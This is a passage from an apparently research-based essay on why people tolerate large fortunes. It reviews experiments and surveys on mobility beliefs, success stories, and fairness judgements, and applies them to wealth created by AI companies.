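The table also shows why researchers have disagreed about whether Americans overestimate mobility. Americans estimate the odds of staying in the poorest fifth fairly accurately but overestimate the odds of reaching the richest fifth by half, so the conclusion depends partly on which odds researchers ask about. In 2015 Davidai and Gilovich, who divided the population into fifths, found that Americans were too optimistic about rising, and Kraus and Tan reached a similar conclusion. In the same year Chambers, Swan and Heesacker used thirds and found that Americans were too pessimistic, liberals most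 of all. The top third is much easier to reach than the top fifth, so a vague sense that "a few of them make it" can be too optimistic about the top fifth and too pessimistic about the top third.

Whether people seem too optimistic or too pessimistic also depends on how mobility is measured. Austrians look slightly too pessimistic when their beliefs are compared with estimates of how children move between income groups. But Schwarz and Warum (2023) note in *Don't Stop Believin'* that they look too optimistic when the measure is how closely sons' earnings follow their fathers'. Average guesses also understate how wrong individuals are. Americans' average guess of how many children would reach the richest fifth was 3.9 children too high, while the typical individual was off by about 10.

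So it is fair to say that Americans overrate the chance of going from rags to riches, but not that people everywhere do. These questions are also about poor children in general, and a person can be pessimistic about those children's chances but still expect great things for themselves or their family. Schwarz and Warum cite Kraus and Tan's finding that people overestimate mobility more when they think about people like themselves. Moore and colleagues have since corrected people's forecasts of their own incomes.

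### What people do when they hear that mobility is low

Shariff, Wiwad and Aknin reported in 2016 that people were more tolerant of inequality in countries with more mobility. They also found in experiments that people became more tolerant when led to believe that mobility was high. These findings support the error view's claim that beliefs about mobility affect tolerance of inequality, but the view also requires that people who become less tolerant want different policies.

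Alesina and colleagues tested whether information about social mobility changes beliefs and policy views among about 8,600 people in five countries. A random half watched two short animations, based on academic research, about how rarely poor children become rich and rich children become poor. The viewers' estimate of the share of poor children who would stay in the poorest fifth rose by 9.7 percentage points. When Americans answered again a week later, more than half of the effect remained. Yet an index of nine questions, most about taxes and public spending, rose by only 0.013 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

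The experiment tested the effect of pessimism more than the effect of accurate information. Everyone saw the same message, including Europeans who were already too pessimistic, so the animations made many of their beliefs less accurate. Viewers rated a poor child's chance of reaching the richest fifth lower when they answered in words, but their numerical estimates did not change. Americans' tendency to overestimate that chance therefore remained largely uncorrected.

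Alesina and colleagues found that, across the five countries, people who expected one more child in 100 to reach the richest fifth wanted a tax rate on the top 1% that was about 0.04 percentage points lower, after adjusting for politics, income and other differences. Americans overestimated the number of children by 3.9 on average, which would correspond to a tax rate less than 0.2 points lower. Careless answers make such links look weaker than they are, but even if the true link were five times as strong, the whole overestimate would correspond to a tax rate less than one point lower. Errors of this size about mobility cannot explain much of the gap between what Meltzer and Richard predicted and what voters do.

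### The size of the gap, and who pays

In a 2011 study, Norton and Ariely asked more than 5,000 Americans how much of the country's wealth each fifth of the population owned. They guessed, on average, that the richest fifth owned about 59%, when the true figure was about 84%. The question's format helped produce that result. Five equal groups would each own 20%, and people who are unsure tend to start from that number and stay too close to it. Eriksson and Simpson showed the effect of the format in 2012 by asking for the average household wealth in each group, which is logically the same question. The answers were more accurate, and people also said they would accept more inequality.

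The evidence is clearer for pay at the top. Hoy, Page and colleagues (2025), in *Political Polarization, Wage Inequality and Preferences for Redistribution*, surveyed more than 9,000 people in Australia, France, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The average chief executive of a listed American company earned 269 times as much as the average full-time worker. Americans guessed 18 times and thought it should be 5. Question wording is unlikely to explain an error that large. The same kind of error defeated the tax in the five-person example, because people who underestimate the highest incomes will usually underestimate the mean.

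Correcting people's beliefs about pay gaps made almost no difference, on average, to their support for higher taxes or spending. Hoy and colleagues told one group the true pay ratio for chief executives in their country, and another group how much more the best-paid tenth of workers earned than the worst-paid tenth. The sample was large enough to rule out all but tiny effects. The top of the margin of error was an increase of 0.025 standard deviations in support for higher taxes and 0.033 in support for spending and similar measures.

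Palomino and Sebastian (2026) found the same result for wealth in *Wealth inequality and preferences in the design of a Wealth Tax*. They showed people in the United Kingdom and Spain the true distribution of wealth, and those who had been wrong about it changed their view of inequality but not of a wealth tax. However, more than 80% of respondents already supported such a tax before they saw this information, so there were few opponents to persuade. Misjudging inequality had not kept these supporters from wanting to tax wealth.

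The one striking success in changing policy views came from telling people who pays a tax. For *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton, Saez and Stantcheva gave about 4,000 Americans personalised information on inequality and taxes. The information greatly changed their views of inequality but hardly changed their views of most policies. The exception was the federal tax on large inheritances, for which support doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

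The error view seems partly right, because many people who opposed the estate tax apparently thought it would fall on ordinary families. But people can make this mistake about how a tax works without expecting to be rich. This also suggests that a proposal to tax AI fortunes would gain more support from stating plainly who would pay than from describing how large the fortunes are.

### Why beliefs move more than policy views

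Support for a tax depends on believing that the gap is large, that it is unfair, that the tax would reduce it, and that the government would use the money well. A new fact may change only the first of these beliefs. When Hoy and colleagues told people about pay ratios, their views on whether people get rich through hard work or luck did not change. Support for redistribution was closely associated with those views, but apparently not with the size of the gap.

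The effect can also be much weaker on some judgments than on others. Among left-wing respondents in the experiment by Alesina and colleagues, the animations raised the share who called unequal opportunity a very serious problem by about 10 percentage points. Support for the estate tax rose by about 3 points, which is borderline statistically significant. The tax rate they wanted for the richest 1% rose by about half a point, which is far from statistically significant. Support rose most for policies meant to expand opportunity, such as spending on schools and health. This makes sense, because hearing that poor children tend to stay poor is a direct reason to help them and only an indirect reason to tax billionaires.

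Another reason is that the people who change their beliefs may not be those who would gain. Schwarz and Warum showed an Austrian version of the animations to a random half of about 2,800 people. Viewers' average estimate of how many poor children out of 100 stay in the poorest fifth rose by 5.3. It rose by 8.6 among high earners but only 1.7 among low earners, although both groups had started with similar estimates. Schwarz and Warum found the same pattern in data from earlier experiments in Germany and in the United States, where the estimate rose by 9.9 among high earners and 5.4 among low earners. Smaller samples in France and the United Kingdom suggested the opposite pattern.

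Schwarz and Warum suspect that poorer people hold on to the belief because they need it. Someone who works hard for a low wage has a motive to believe that effort pays off, even when statistics about other people's children suggest otherwise. Two findings fit this explanation. Low earners did accept the news that rich children stay rich, which does not threaten their own hopes. Low earners over 55 without children, who have less reason to hold on to this hope, changed their estimates about as much as high earners did, though this result is only suggestive because the subgroup was small.

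If they are right, the error view and the aspirational view are more alike than they seem. People would overrate their odds because they aspire, rather than the reverse, and facts alone would rarely correct the error. But this hope did not lead low earners in Austria to defend the rich. Support for a wealth tax was more than 10% higher among people who saw the animations, and low and middle earners seem to have contributed to the increase.

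### Why left and right respond differently

In the five-country experiment, the animations changed beliefs about mobility as much on the right as on the left. Only left-wing respondents then wanted more redistribution, and their redistribution index rose by 0.052 standard deviations. Right-wing respondents accepted that poor children rarely move up, but four in five of them distrusted the government or thought it unsuited to the job. If anything, the animations made them more doubtful that the government could do much about low mobility.

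In an experiment by Hoy and colleagues, information about pay gaps clearly changed the answers of only one political group, people who described themselves as far right on economic policy. Among those in this group who saw no information, about 26% said the government should do more for children from poor families even if taxes rose. The share was 15.6 points higher among those who learned about pay gaps. The 100 experts asked to predict the results had expected the information to work only on the left, with the smallest effects on the far right.

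This result deserves some caution because it comes from a small part of the sample, was weaker on questions about taxes than on questions about spending, and was relatively small in Sweden. The far right also had the most room to move toward agreement, since 76% of the far left already agreed with the same proposal. That cannot fully explain the result, because the ordinary right also had room to move and did not. Hoy and colleagues add that people on the far right may respond more to information of any kind, in which case a message against redistribution might have moved them just as far the other way.

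It may also matter that one kind of fact is easier to blame on the government than the other. A conservative who hears that poor children stay poor can blame bad schools or the welfare system, and so ask for less government, but the pay of chief executives is harder to blame on the government. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would fit both experiments. It matters for AI because the fortunes of AI founders look more like executive pay than like poor children's lack of opportunity.

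### Two trials on AI

Researchers registered two trials in 2026 that apply the same method to AI. In late October, the public registry listed no results for either.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to survey 1,500 people in the second half of June. A third would watch a video about technologies that replace workers, another third would watch one about technologies that make workers' labour more valuable, and the rest would watch one on an unrelated idea in economics. Participants would then answer questions about jobs, their own prospects, redistribution and the regulation of AI.

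Near the end, a random half of participants would read that economists believe AI may raise the returns to owning capital, such as company shares, software and data centres, and that richer households own most of it. Questions on wealth inequality and taxes on capital follow immediately. This is the closest test so far of whether people accept concentrated AI wealth because they have not thought about who owns it. But because the statement comes after the questions about personal prospects, the trial cannot show whether it makes people less hopeful about their own future.

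*Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (Okubo and Wagner, 2026) uses a long-running Japanese survey with about 9,000 expected respondents. Respondents first guess how many of every 100 workers in Japan have jobs with high exposure to AI, meaning AI can do or assist with many of the tasks. A random half then see a published estimate, with a note that the effects differ from job to job. All respondents then say whether they support reducing the gap between rich and poor, and whether they support equal payments to everyone or cuts in the consumption tax, both funded by higher taxes later. The first round was due to end on November 30, 2026, and Okubo and Wagner will repeat the questions in early 2027 to see whether any effect lasts.

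The Japanese trial mainly tests fear of losing work rather than a mistaken hope of getting rich. One of its questions has also become harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Japanese government announced a temporary cut in the consumption tax on food, so respondents may now be judging a real policy that they associate with the government. Okubo and Wagner therefore give more weight to the question about rich and poor.

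Both trials may be too small to detect effects of the usual size. Okubo and Wagner calculate that theirs has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. By the same formula, Bottan and Preuss's trial has the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.14 from the statement about capital, or a difference of about 0.18 between videos. In the experiment on pay, the average effect was almost certainly below 0.04. If the AI trials find no effect, they will have ruled out a large change in views but not a small one.

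## The view that success stories make great fortunes acceptable

Researchers who gave people statistics about mobility and pay changed many of their beliefs but few of their views on policy. One explanation is that people learn about wealth mostly from stories about those who became rich, and a few minutes of statistics cannot outweigh years of such stories. If so, these stories could keep people tolerant of large fortunes even when they know their own income rank.

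A story could make a fortune acceptable in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- "I could be next." The audience becomes more hopeful about its own prospects. This is the aspirational explanation, with a story as the source of the hope.
- "They earned it." The audience decides that the winner deserves the money. Someone who expects to stay poor can believe this.
- "All will gain." The audience expects the winners' success to make everyone better off, whoever deserves it.

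In Meltzer and Richard's model, the prospect that everyone will gain is a poor reason to leave great fortunes alone. If AI tripled every income in the five-person example, the person earning 27 would earn 81 and the mean would be 90. A 50% tax would then leave that person with a net gain of 4.5 instead of 1.5. Widespread wealth protects great fortunes only if people fear that a tax would stop the growth, or if they become too comfortable to care.

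### Why stories might outweigh statistics

In *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility*, the political scientist Eunji Kim makes the best-developed case that stories influence what people believe. Americans' chances of earning more than their parents have fallen for decades, and the news has covered the decline. Kim analysed 9,341 *New York Times* articles on mobility from 2000 to 2019 and found that their wording was mostly negative. Yet shortly before the pandemic, around 70% of Americans told pollsters that a person could still move up through hard work.

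Kim's explanation is that most people see little news and a lot of entertainment. *America's Got Talent*, a televised talent contest, usually draws more than 10 million viewers, while Fox News averages about 3 million in the evening. People absorbed in a story are also less likely to look for objections than people following an argument, and they identify more easily with a contestant who cleans pools for a living than with a statistic.

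Direct experience of other people's lives can also change beliefs. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Cecilia Mo described her research with Katharine Conn on Teach for America, which sends graduates to teach in poor schools. Applicants who just made the admission cutoff later saw more structural inequality than those who just missed it. The two groups had been almost identical, so the difference probably came from teaching in those schools.

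But stories do not always change beliefs more than statistics do. Lewis (2021), in *Achievement Unlocked*, summarises an experiment by Callaghan and colleagues on the wealth gap between Black and white Americans. Some participants saw data, some read one person's story and some got both. The data corrected people's estimates better than the story did, and the improvement lasted at least 18 months. However, the researchers gave participants the data, whereas at home far more people choose a talent show than a chart. Stories may therefore have more influence because more people see them, even if data are more persuasive to those who read them.

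Support for the American estate tax doubled when Kuziemko and colleagues told people how few estates pay it. The participants did not also hear from a lobbyist about a family business. The law professor Goldburn Maynard argues that in the public debate, the story of the smart, hardworking entrepreneur persuaded people more than the facts did, according to the University of Louisville's *In estate tax debate, this narrative trumps facts* (2024).

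### What rags-to-riches television changes

Kim first measured how common rags-to-riches programmes are. A programme counted as one if it had three elements: ordinary Americans, hard work, and a prize that could change their lives, such as a recording contract or a million dollars. Among competitive reality and game shows broadcast in the United States between 2015 and 2017, 71.3% had all three elements and only 1.8% had none. Eight of the ten most popular shows were rags-to-riches programmes.

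Kim then ran two experiments, one online with 763 people in 2016 and one in person with 203 people in 2018. For the second, Kim drove a truck fitted with screens to farmers' markets, flea markets and festivals in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and visitors received $10 for taking part. A randomly assigned group watched a clip of under five minutes from one of four shows. In one clip, two young entrepreneurs win an investment for their chewable coffee pouches, and in another a deaf singer reaches the next round. The comparison group watched a clip of a trainer calming an aggressive dog, which also has a happy ending but doesn't show anyone getting richer.

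Everyone then rated four statements about mobility, such as the claim that a poor person in the United States can become well-off by working hard. Kim combined the answers into a scale, shown here from 0 to 100.

| Participants | Effect of the clip on belief in mobility | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Online, everyone | +5.5 | Yes |
| Online, Republicans | +15.0 | Yes |
| Online, Democrats | +1.1 | No |
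| In person, everyone | +6.8 | Yes |
| In person, Republicans | +8.5 | Borderline |
| In person, Democrats | +6.1 | No |

The overall effect in person was more than half as large as the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the comparison group. The clips worked best on people who already thought society was fair. In the two samples combined, belief in mobility rose by about 15 points among participants who scored high on a measure of that attitude. It fell by about 3 points among those who scored low, perhaps because sceptics find a cheerful story about a lucky break annoying.

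In *The American Mirage* (2025), a book on the research, Kim writes that the appeal of these stories "easily bypasses entrenched partisan loyalties" (quoted in Columbia Magazine, 2025). That is true of the audience, since Kim found that Democrats and Republicans watched about the same number of such shows. But in the online experiment, almost all of the change in beliefs was among Republicans.

To see whether the pattern holds outside an experiment, Kim surveyed 3,004 Americans in 2018 about 30 programmes, 12 of which told rags-to-riches stories. After adjusting for income, party, general optimism and many other factors, people who regularly watched six or more of the 12 scored 4 points higher on belief in mobility than people who watched none. Having immigrant parents raised the score by about as much. The actual rate of mobility in a person's county made little difference.

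People who believe in the American Dream may choose shows that celebrate it. Kim partly guarded against this by also asking about sports and about reality shows without the rags-to-riches story, but a single survey cannot rule it out. One clip added 5.5 to 6.8 points within minutes, while years of regular viewing were associated with a difference of only 4 points. If the effect of every episode lasted, that difference would be much larger, so most of the effect probably wears off. Imprecise answers about viewing habits could also have made the link look weaker than it is.

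Kim's article measures beliefs about Americans in general, not people's hopes for themselves. Columbia Magazine's *How Reality TV Oversells the American Dream* reports that viewing is also correlated with an inflated sense of one's own economic prospects. This is the closest this research comes to measuring the belief that "I could be next", but it doesn't show that viewing causes that belief.

### Whether policy views follow

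According to Ingram Academic's catalogue entry for *The American Mirage*, the shows have the effect of "dampening support for redistributive policies". The experimental evidence for this in Kim's article comes from 119 people at a market in Quakertown, Pennsylvania, in 2019. Some watched the deaf singer or the inventor of a cleaning sponge. The others watched a couple win half a million dollars by luck, in a clip that Kim edited to remove any sign of talent or effort.

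People who watched clips of hard work being rewarded were 17.5 percentage points more likely to say that the rich are rich because they worked harder, though that gap could be due to chance. They scored about 10 points higher out of 100 on tolerance of inequality and about 8 points higher on opposition to redistribution, though the margin of error for the redistribution result runs from just below zero to more than 16. The clips did not make people blame the poor more.

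This is weak evidence for "they earned it". Nobody in the experiment watched a neutral clip, so the difference may be partly due to an undeserved jackpot making people less tolerant. It is also unclear whether any change in policy views would have lasted beyond the experiment.

### One billionaire or seven

Success stories are usually about one person, and this may matter as much as the plot. In eight studies with 2,800 participants, Walker, Tepper and Gilovich (2021) found that people judged inequality as fairer when they saw an individual at the top rather than a group. SciTechDaily's *Americans Love the Billionaire, but Hate the Billionaires' Club* (2021) describes one of these studies, on executive pay, which had 201 participants. Half read that the chief executives of America's 350 largest companies had gone from earning 48 times as much as the average worker in 1995 to 372 times. The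 rest read the same figures about the chief executive of one company, Avnet, and thought this executive should earn a significantly higher multiple of the average worker's pay than the first group thought right for chief executives in general.

In another study, which used a *Forbes* magazine cover, half of the participants saw seven billionaires whom few people would recognise, and the others saw one of the seven. Those who saw one billionaire wrote less angry comments, gave more credit to talent and hard work, and were less in favour of an inheritance tax. ScienceAlert reports that the study had 400 participants.

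The significant differences in these studies were probably several times larger than the usual effect of telling people about inequality, because a difference must be fairly large to be statistically significant in samples this small. In a simple comparison, it must reach about 0.28 standard deviations between two groups of 100, and about 0.2 between two groups of 200. However, small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

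Another weakness of the cover study is that seven fortunes add up to more money than one. A different study in the series avoided this by telling participants either the average wealth of the 25 richest Americans or the wealth of one very rich person. Participants again thought that the individual had acquired the money more fairly. But Reynolds (2021) notes in *People think that individual billionaires are more deserving than "the rich" as a group* that those who read about the group were only marginally more in favour of a wealth tax. The effect on judgments of fairness seems solid, but the effect on support for the tax seems less certain.

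Walker, Tepper and Gilovich think that people explain an individual's success by character and a group's success by circumstances. In a final study that supports this, participants read about a rich Bollywood actor, and those who also learned about his family's connections in the film industry were more supportive of a wealth tax. *Where Does the Money Come From?* reports that people who see the rich in more human terms support redistribution less because they assume the money was earned. *Just Like My CEO* (2026) argues that seeing a chief executive as similar to oneself can also make a large pay gap acceptable.

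This view does not depend on people hoping to become rich. A reader can admire a billionaire on a magazine cover and oppose taxing the billionaire's fortune without ever expecting to have a fortune of their own.

### Changing the story about famous billionaires

If people accept great fortunes because they believe the owners earned them, showing that luck played a large part should raise support for taxing those fortunes. *Billionaire Superstar* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof, 2024) tested this with 9,013 Americans, far more than the other experiments on stories included. Each participant answered questions about Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg or Michael Bloomberg. Some then learned that the man's fortune owed much to things other than honest hard work. In Bezos's case, they read part of an interview in which he credits luck for much of Amazon's success.

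Participants believed what they were told about the billionaire and admired him less, but their views on taxes hardly changed. Perez-Truglia and Yusof suggest that people find a higher tax hard to justify if skill and effort played even a small part in making the fortune. The finding is a serious problem for the idea that fortunes survive because of flattering stories. It does not quite refute that idea, because damaging a familiar man's reputation may work differently from building up a stranger's.

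Seeing a picture of one of the billionaire's luxury homes, with its price and a description, did raise participants' preferred top income tax rate, to 2 percentage points above the 42.5% that the comparison group chose. It also made them more favourable to other taxes on the rich. A comparison of the billionaire's hourly earnings with an ordinary American's raised the preferred tax rate by a similar amount, but that effect had vanished a month later, while about half of most other effects remained. The academics whom Perez-Truglia and Yusof asked for forecasts had expected each kind of information to add between 5 and 10 points.

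Even if vivid material works better than statistics, it may not protect the rich, because a success story includes the mansion as well as the years in the garage.

### The stories told about AI

AI has produced many success stories. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported that the three founders of Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models, had become billionaires at 22. Anthropic's seven co-founders became far richer. These stories have two of Kim's three elements, hard work and a visible reward, but mostly lack the third, an ordinary person. They therefore seem better suited to convincing people that the founders earned their fortunes than that they could get rich themselves.

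Most people can more easily picture themselves as small investors, but the rewards are smaller. Someone who bought $1,000 of Anthropic shares at the offer price had gained about $171 by the end of the first day. Colleagues who hear about that gain can wish they had bought shares too. A gain of that size gives people a reason to care about the share price, but only a small stake in protecting the founders' billions.

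In the boldest stories, everyone becomes rich. Musk told the British prime minister in November 2023 that AI would bring a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke of "universal extreme wealth" in a podcast with the comedian Theo Von dated July 23, 2025 (Metacast, *#599*, 2025; Moneywise, *Sam Altman wants ‘universal extreme wealth’ for all Americans*). He told Von that he would rather people owned a share of what AI creates than received monthly cheques (Rude Vulture, *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*).

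In this story, people become rich because someone gives them a share, not because they win a contest, as in a talent show. Anyone who believes the promise therefore has grounds to ask when the share will arrive and how large it will be. A year later, the AI newsletter The Algorithm ran an item about Altman's promise under a much more modest title, *Your family's $300 stake in OpenAI* (2026).

People also hear stories of loss, often from the same executives. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, in the conversation with Von, agreed with almost all of the comedian's doubts about work and human purpose before offering a hopeful vision. Weeks later Altman called today's young people the luckiest generation. Fortune (2025) reported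 the remark alongside a weak job market for recent graduates and a surge in layoffs that July, nearly half of them related to AI and "technological updates".

A young graduate who hears all this is told that the founders are brilliant, that work is disappearing and that everyone will be rich. The research on other fortunes suggests only that the first message will make the founders seem more deserving. None of these experiments varied a story about a fortune made in AI. Perez-Truglia and Yusof came closest, because their participants judged Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build AI, but they judged them as billionaires in general. The experiments also didn't test a promise that everyone will gain. Bottan and Preuss's trial came close with a video about technologies that make workers' labour more valuable, but the video doesn't cover who gets rich from them.

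## The view that fairness and ideology outweigh personal prospects

Another view is that people judge taxes on the rich by how the rich got their money and what the government has a right to do about it, regardless of their own prospects. Suppose two people both believe hard work explains most success, but one expects to become rich and the other expects to stay poor. They will vote similarly if fairness and ideology matter most, but if aspiration matters most, the one who expects to become rich will be clearly more opposed to taxing the rich.

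### How families learn different lessons about effort

Piketty (1995), in *Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics*, began with a voting pattern that self-interest explains badly. These are the average shares voting for left-wing parties in six Western countries, from surveys between 1949 and 1966 that mostly used manual and non-manual work to stand for low and high income:

| | Parents had a low income | Parents had a high income |
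|---|---|---|
| Voter has a low income | 72% | 49% |
| Voter has a high income | 38% | 24% |

Voters' own incomes made a difference of 25 to 34 percentage points, and their parents' incomes 14 to 23 points. A voter who cares only about money has no obvious reason to be influenced by their parents' incomes.

Piketty argues that families want the same outcome but learn different lessons about how to achieve it. In his model, a child from a poor family has a chance *p* + *θe* of earning a high income, where *e* is effort and *θ* is how much effort helps. A child from a rich family has a chance *q* + *θe*, where *q* is larger than *p*. Every voter wants the tax rate that is best for poor children, who gain from redistribution but lose if taxes discourage effort. That rate is proportional to (*q* − *p*)/*θ*². Voters who think effort matters half as much therefore want a tax rate four times as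 high, up to the limit of 100%.

These disagreements can last for generations. Suppose that poor children have a 20% chance of a high income without special effort, and that each unit of effort adds 5 percentage points. One family believes that the starting chance is 22% and that each unit adds only 4 points. Effort seems less worthwhile to them, so they put in 2 units instead of the 2.5 they would choose if they knew the true odds. They expect a 30% chance of success and have exactly that, so nothing in their experience contradicts them. To discover their mistake, they would have to work harder than they think sensible. They also want a tax rate more than one and a half times as high as they would with correct beliefs.

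Families that doubt the value of effort rise less often, so more of them end up with low incomes. People who have risen or fallen come from both families that doubt effort and families that believe in it, which is why their votes lie between those of people who stayed poor and people who stayed rich. Piketty cites Italian data in which more than 80% of voters with left-wing parents voted for the left, whatever their class and whether or not they had changed class.

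Piketty concedes that selfish, forward-looking voters could produce the same voting pattern if ability persisted in families over several generations. A poor voter with rich parents might then expect their children to recover. But such voters would still need a belief about how success passes from parents to children, and he thinks explaining this belief would lead back to a theory much like his.

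### How a country's beliefs can sustain themselves

In *Fairness and Redistribution* (2005), Alesina and Angeletos applied a similar idea to whole countries. In the surveys they used, 60% of Americans believed that the poor could become rich if they just tried hard enough, compared with 29% of Europeans. Incomes before tax were more unequal in the United States, yet its government was smaller, at about 30% of the economy compared with 45% in Europe. Meltzer and Richard's model would predict a larger government where incomes are more unequal.

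Voters in Alesina and Angeletos's model care about their own income but also dislike it when people get more or less than their talent and effort deserve. The government cannot tell earned income from lucky income, so it has to tax both. Taxes discourage effort but leave luck unchanged, so a high tax makes luck a larger part of the inequality that remains.

Suppose that without taxes, talent and effort account for 80% of the variation in incomes and luck for 20%. In the model, people who expect a 50% tax earn half as much through talent and effort. The earned part of the variation therefore falls to a quarter of its former size, from 80 to 20, while luck still contributes 20. Luck now accounts for half of the variation, so voters have a good reason to keep the tax. In a low-tax country, most inequality comes from effort, so voters have a good reason to keep taxes low. Americans and Europeans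 can therefore both be right about their own societies in this model, whereas Piketty's families may be wrong about effort.

Di Tella and Dubra (2013), in a comment also titled *Fairness and Redistribution*, considered the main idea "potentially valid" but challenged the model with an example in which there is no luck, yet the tax rate could still be about 20%, 80% or 99%. Alesina, Angeletos and Cozzi (2013) replied that the example depends on the deciding voter's selfish interest in taxing richer people, and that without this interest the model can produce more than one outcome only if there is luck. They accepted another criticism, that the original paper had misidentified the deciding voter, but showed that their results hold under a different model of elections.

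In this model, AI would increase the demand for redistribution if it made incomes depend less on what people do and more on luck. But the model treats talent as deserved, so voters who think this way might accept the fortunes of AI founders and object to the fortunes of people who happened to own the right shares.

### Beliefs and interests in American surveys

In both theories, beliefs about effort and luck affect how people vote. Fong (2001), in *Social preferences, self-interest, and the demand for redistribution*, compared the effects of these beliefs with those of self-interest, using answers from 2,738 working Americans to a 1998 Gallup survey. Five questions about reducing inequality gave each person a level of support from 1 to 6. The table gives the estimated chance that an otherwise average person would be at the highest level:

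| Comparison | Chance of the strongest support for redistribution |
|---|---|
| Thinks bad luck causes poverty / thinks lack of effort does | 25% / 10% |
| Thinks good luck makes people rich / thinks strong effort does | 23% / 12% |
| Sees little opportunity in America / sees plenty | 29% / 14% |
| Family income under $10,000 / $150,000 or more | 19% / 11% |

Each belief had a larger effect than moving from the lowest income group to the highest. But income, race, sex, education and other measures of people's interests together had roughly as much effect as the three beliefs together.

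The most direct test of aspiration used 333 people with family incomes of at least $75,000 who expected their lives to improve over the next five years and did not worry constantly about bills. They had little to gain from redistribution and good reason to expect even less later. Their beliefs about luck and effort predicted their views on redistribution, but differences in their circumstances did not reliably do so. The weak effect of circumstances is partly due to Fong's choice of people with similar prospects, but the effect of beliefs is harder to explain by aspiration.

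Fong also tested a possible link between the beliefs and self-interest. People who think effort drives success might oppose taxes because they expect taxes to discourage work, as in Piketty's model. If so, they should want less spending on anything that taxes pay for. In a 1990 survey, people who blamed poverty on lack of effort did want less spending on welfare, but they were no less willing to spend on fighting crime or drug addiction, and they wanted more spending on defence. They seem to have objected to helping people they thought undeserving. This fits Alesina and Angeletos better than Piketty, though fewer than 600 people answered each question.

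### Dividing other people's earnings

Surveys cannot fully separate what people think is fair from what they believe about the economy. An American may oppose redistribution because they accept unequal rewards, or because they think American incomes reflect hard work. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) removed this ambiguity in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* by giving 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians the same decisions to make.

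The researchers hired workers online and paired them, assigning $6 to one worker and nothing to the other. Each participant then decided how to divide one pair's money and had no stake in the result. Some participants learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others learned that the winner had been more productive. In another version, a lottery again picked the winner, but each dollar given to the loser cost the winner two dollars.

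| Why one worker had all the money | Americans who divided it equally | Norwegians who divided it equally |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Lottery, with costly sharing | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Higher productivity | 15.3% | 35.6% |

Equal sharing fell greatly in both countries when productivity replaced luck, while the cost of sharing made little difference. This is further evidence that fairness matters more than the economic cost of taxes, although people may worry more about waste when the money is their own.

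Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how common three ideas of fairness are. About 38% of Americans and 43% of Norwegians accepted gaps caused by differences in productivity but rejected those caused by luck. Another 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians accepted gaps even when a lottery had decided who got the money. Another 15% of Americans and 36% of Norwegians wanted equal shares even when one worker had been more productive.

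The Gini coefficient within the pairs averaged 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. Norwegian conservatives accepted less inequality (0.32) than non-conservative Americans (0.40). These are large differences between people who had nothing to gain. However, the stakes were only a few dollars, and "merit" meant doing better at a short code-recognition task, which is very different from building an AI company.

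### What people count as merit

The luck of having helpful parents is easier to mistake for merit than the luck of winning the lottery. In *(In-)equality of Opportunity, Fairness, and Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Müller and Preuss (2022) told half of 2,656 Germans how rarely poor children become rich and rich children become poor. This made them more pessimistic about equal opportunity but did not change how they divided real money between themselves and another person, even when that person came from the poorest or richest tenth of the population. The study was large enough to rule out even small effects.

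In a second experiment, Germans read about a successful young professional. One version emphasised her parents' help, and the other her own responsibility for her success. Readers of the first version gave her less personal credit but transferred about the same share of her income to a low earner. Fehr and colleagues conclude that people treat parents' help as a legitimate source of advantage.

This finding casts some doubt on Trammell and Patel's expectation that inherited AI fortunes will be easier to redistribute, though help with a career differs from inheriting shares in an AI company.

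People might also think entrepreneurs deserve their fortunes because they create jobs. In *Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution* (2025), Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino asked 1,200 Americans from the poorest fifth of the population and 1,146 from the richest fifth to redistribute money from real entrepreneurs to people with low incomes. The entrepreneurs earned more than $100,000 a year and started with $50; the recipients earned less than $10,000 and started with $1. Whether an entrepreneur employed 1,000 workers made no difference to how much participants took. If people judge AI founders in the same way, promising that everyone will gain may do little to protect the founders' wealth from redistribution.

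In their policy brief *Value in equality* (2025), Grimalda, Brunetti and Marino say that many people think merit should count in redistribution. They call the evidence "mixed" on whether poorer people oppose redistribution because they expect to be rich.

People also judge their own success and failure differently. Weber (2023), in *Experience of Social Mobility and Support for Redistribution*, asked about 1,100 people how far they had risen or fallen compared with their parents, and then told a random group what data on pay and education implied about this. People who learned they had done worse than they thought became more supportive of taxing the rich and spending on the poor, and concluded that society offered less opportunity. People who learned they had done better than they thought did not change their views on either.

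Weber attributes this to self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. Neither group changed its estimate of how much it personally stood to gain from redistribution, which counts against the simpler explanation of selfish calculation. A survey of 26 countries shows the same one-sided pattern.

On Weber's account, people in a society where no one rises or falls would want less redistribution, because fewer of them would have a fall to blame on the system. If AI stopped people from rising or falling, this account would predict the opposite of Benabou and Ok's model. If AI pushed many people below their parents' position, both could predict more support for redistribution.

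### Who has a claim to AI wealth

If people care about how the rich got their money, they might judge income gaps caused by AI differently from other gaps. *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution* (Vesely and Amaris, 2025) tested this by asking 750 participants to choose the income distributions they preferred in hypothetical scenarios. The initial gap could be due to the use of AI in some scenarios but not in others. Participants chose somewhat more equal distributions in the AI scenarios. The shift was "not dramatic", and Vesely and Amaris do not think it calls for a fundamental change in redistributive policy.

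This suggests people see income gained with AI as slightly less deserved, but not as a windfall like a lottery prize. The scenarios covered using AI, and people may judge fortunes made from owning AI companies differently.

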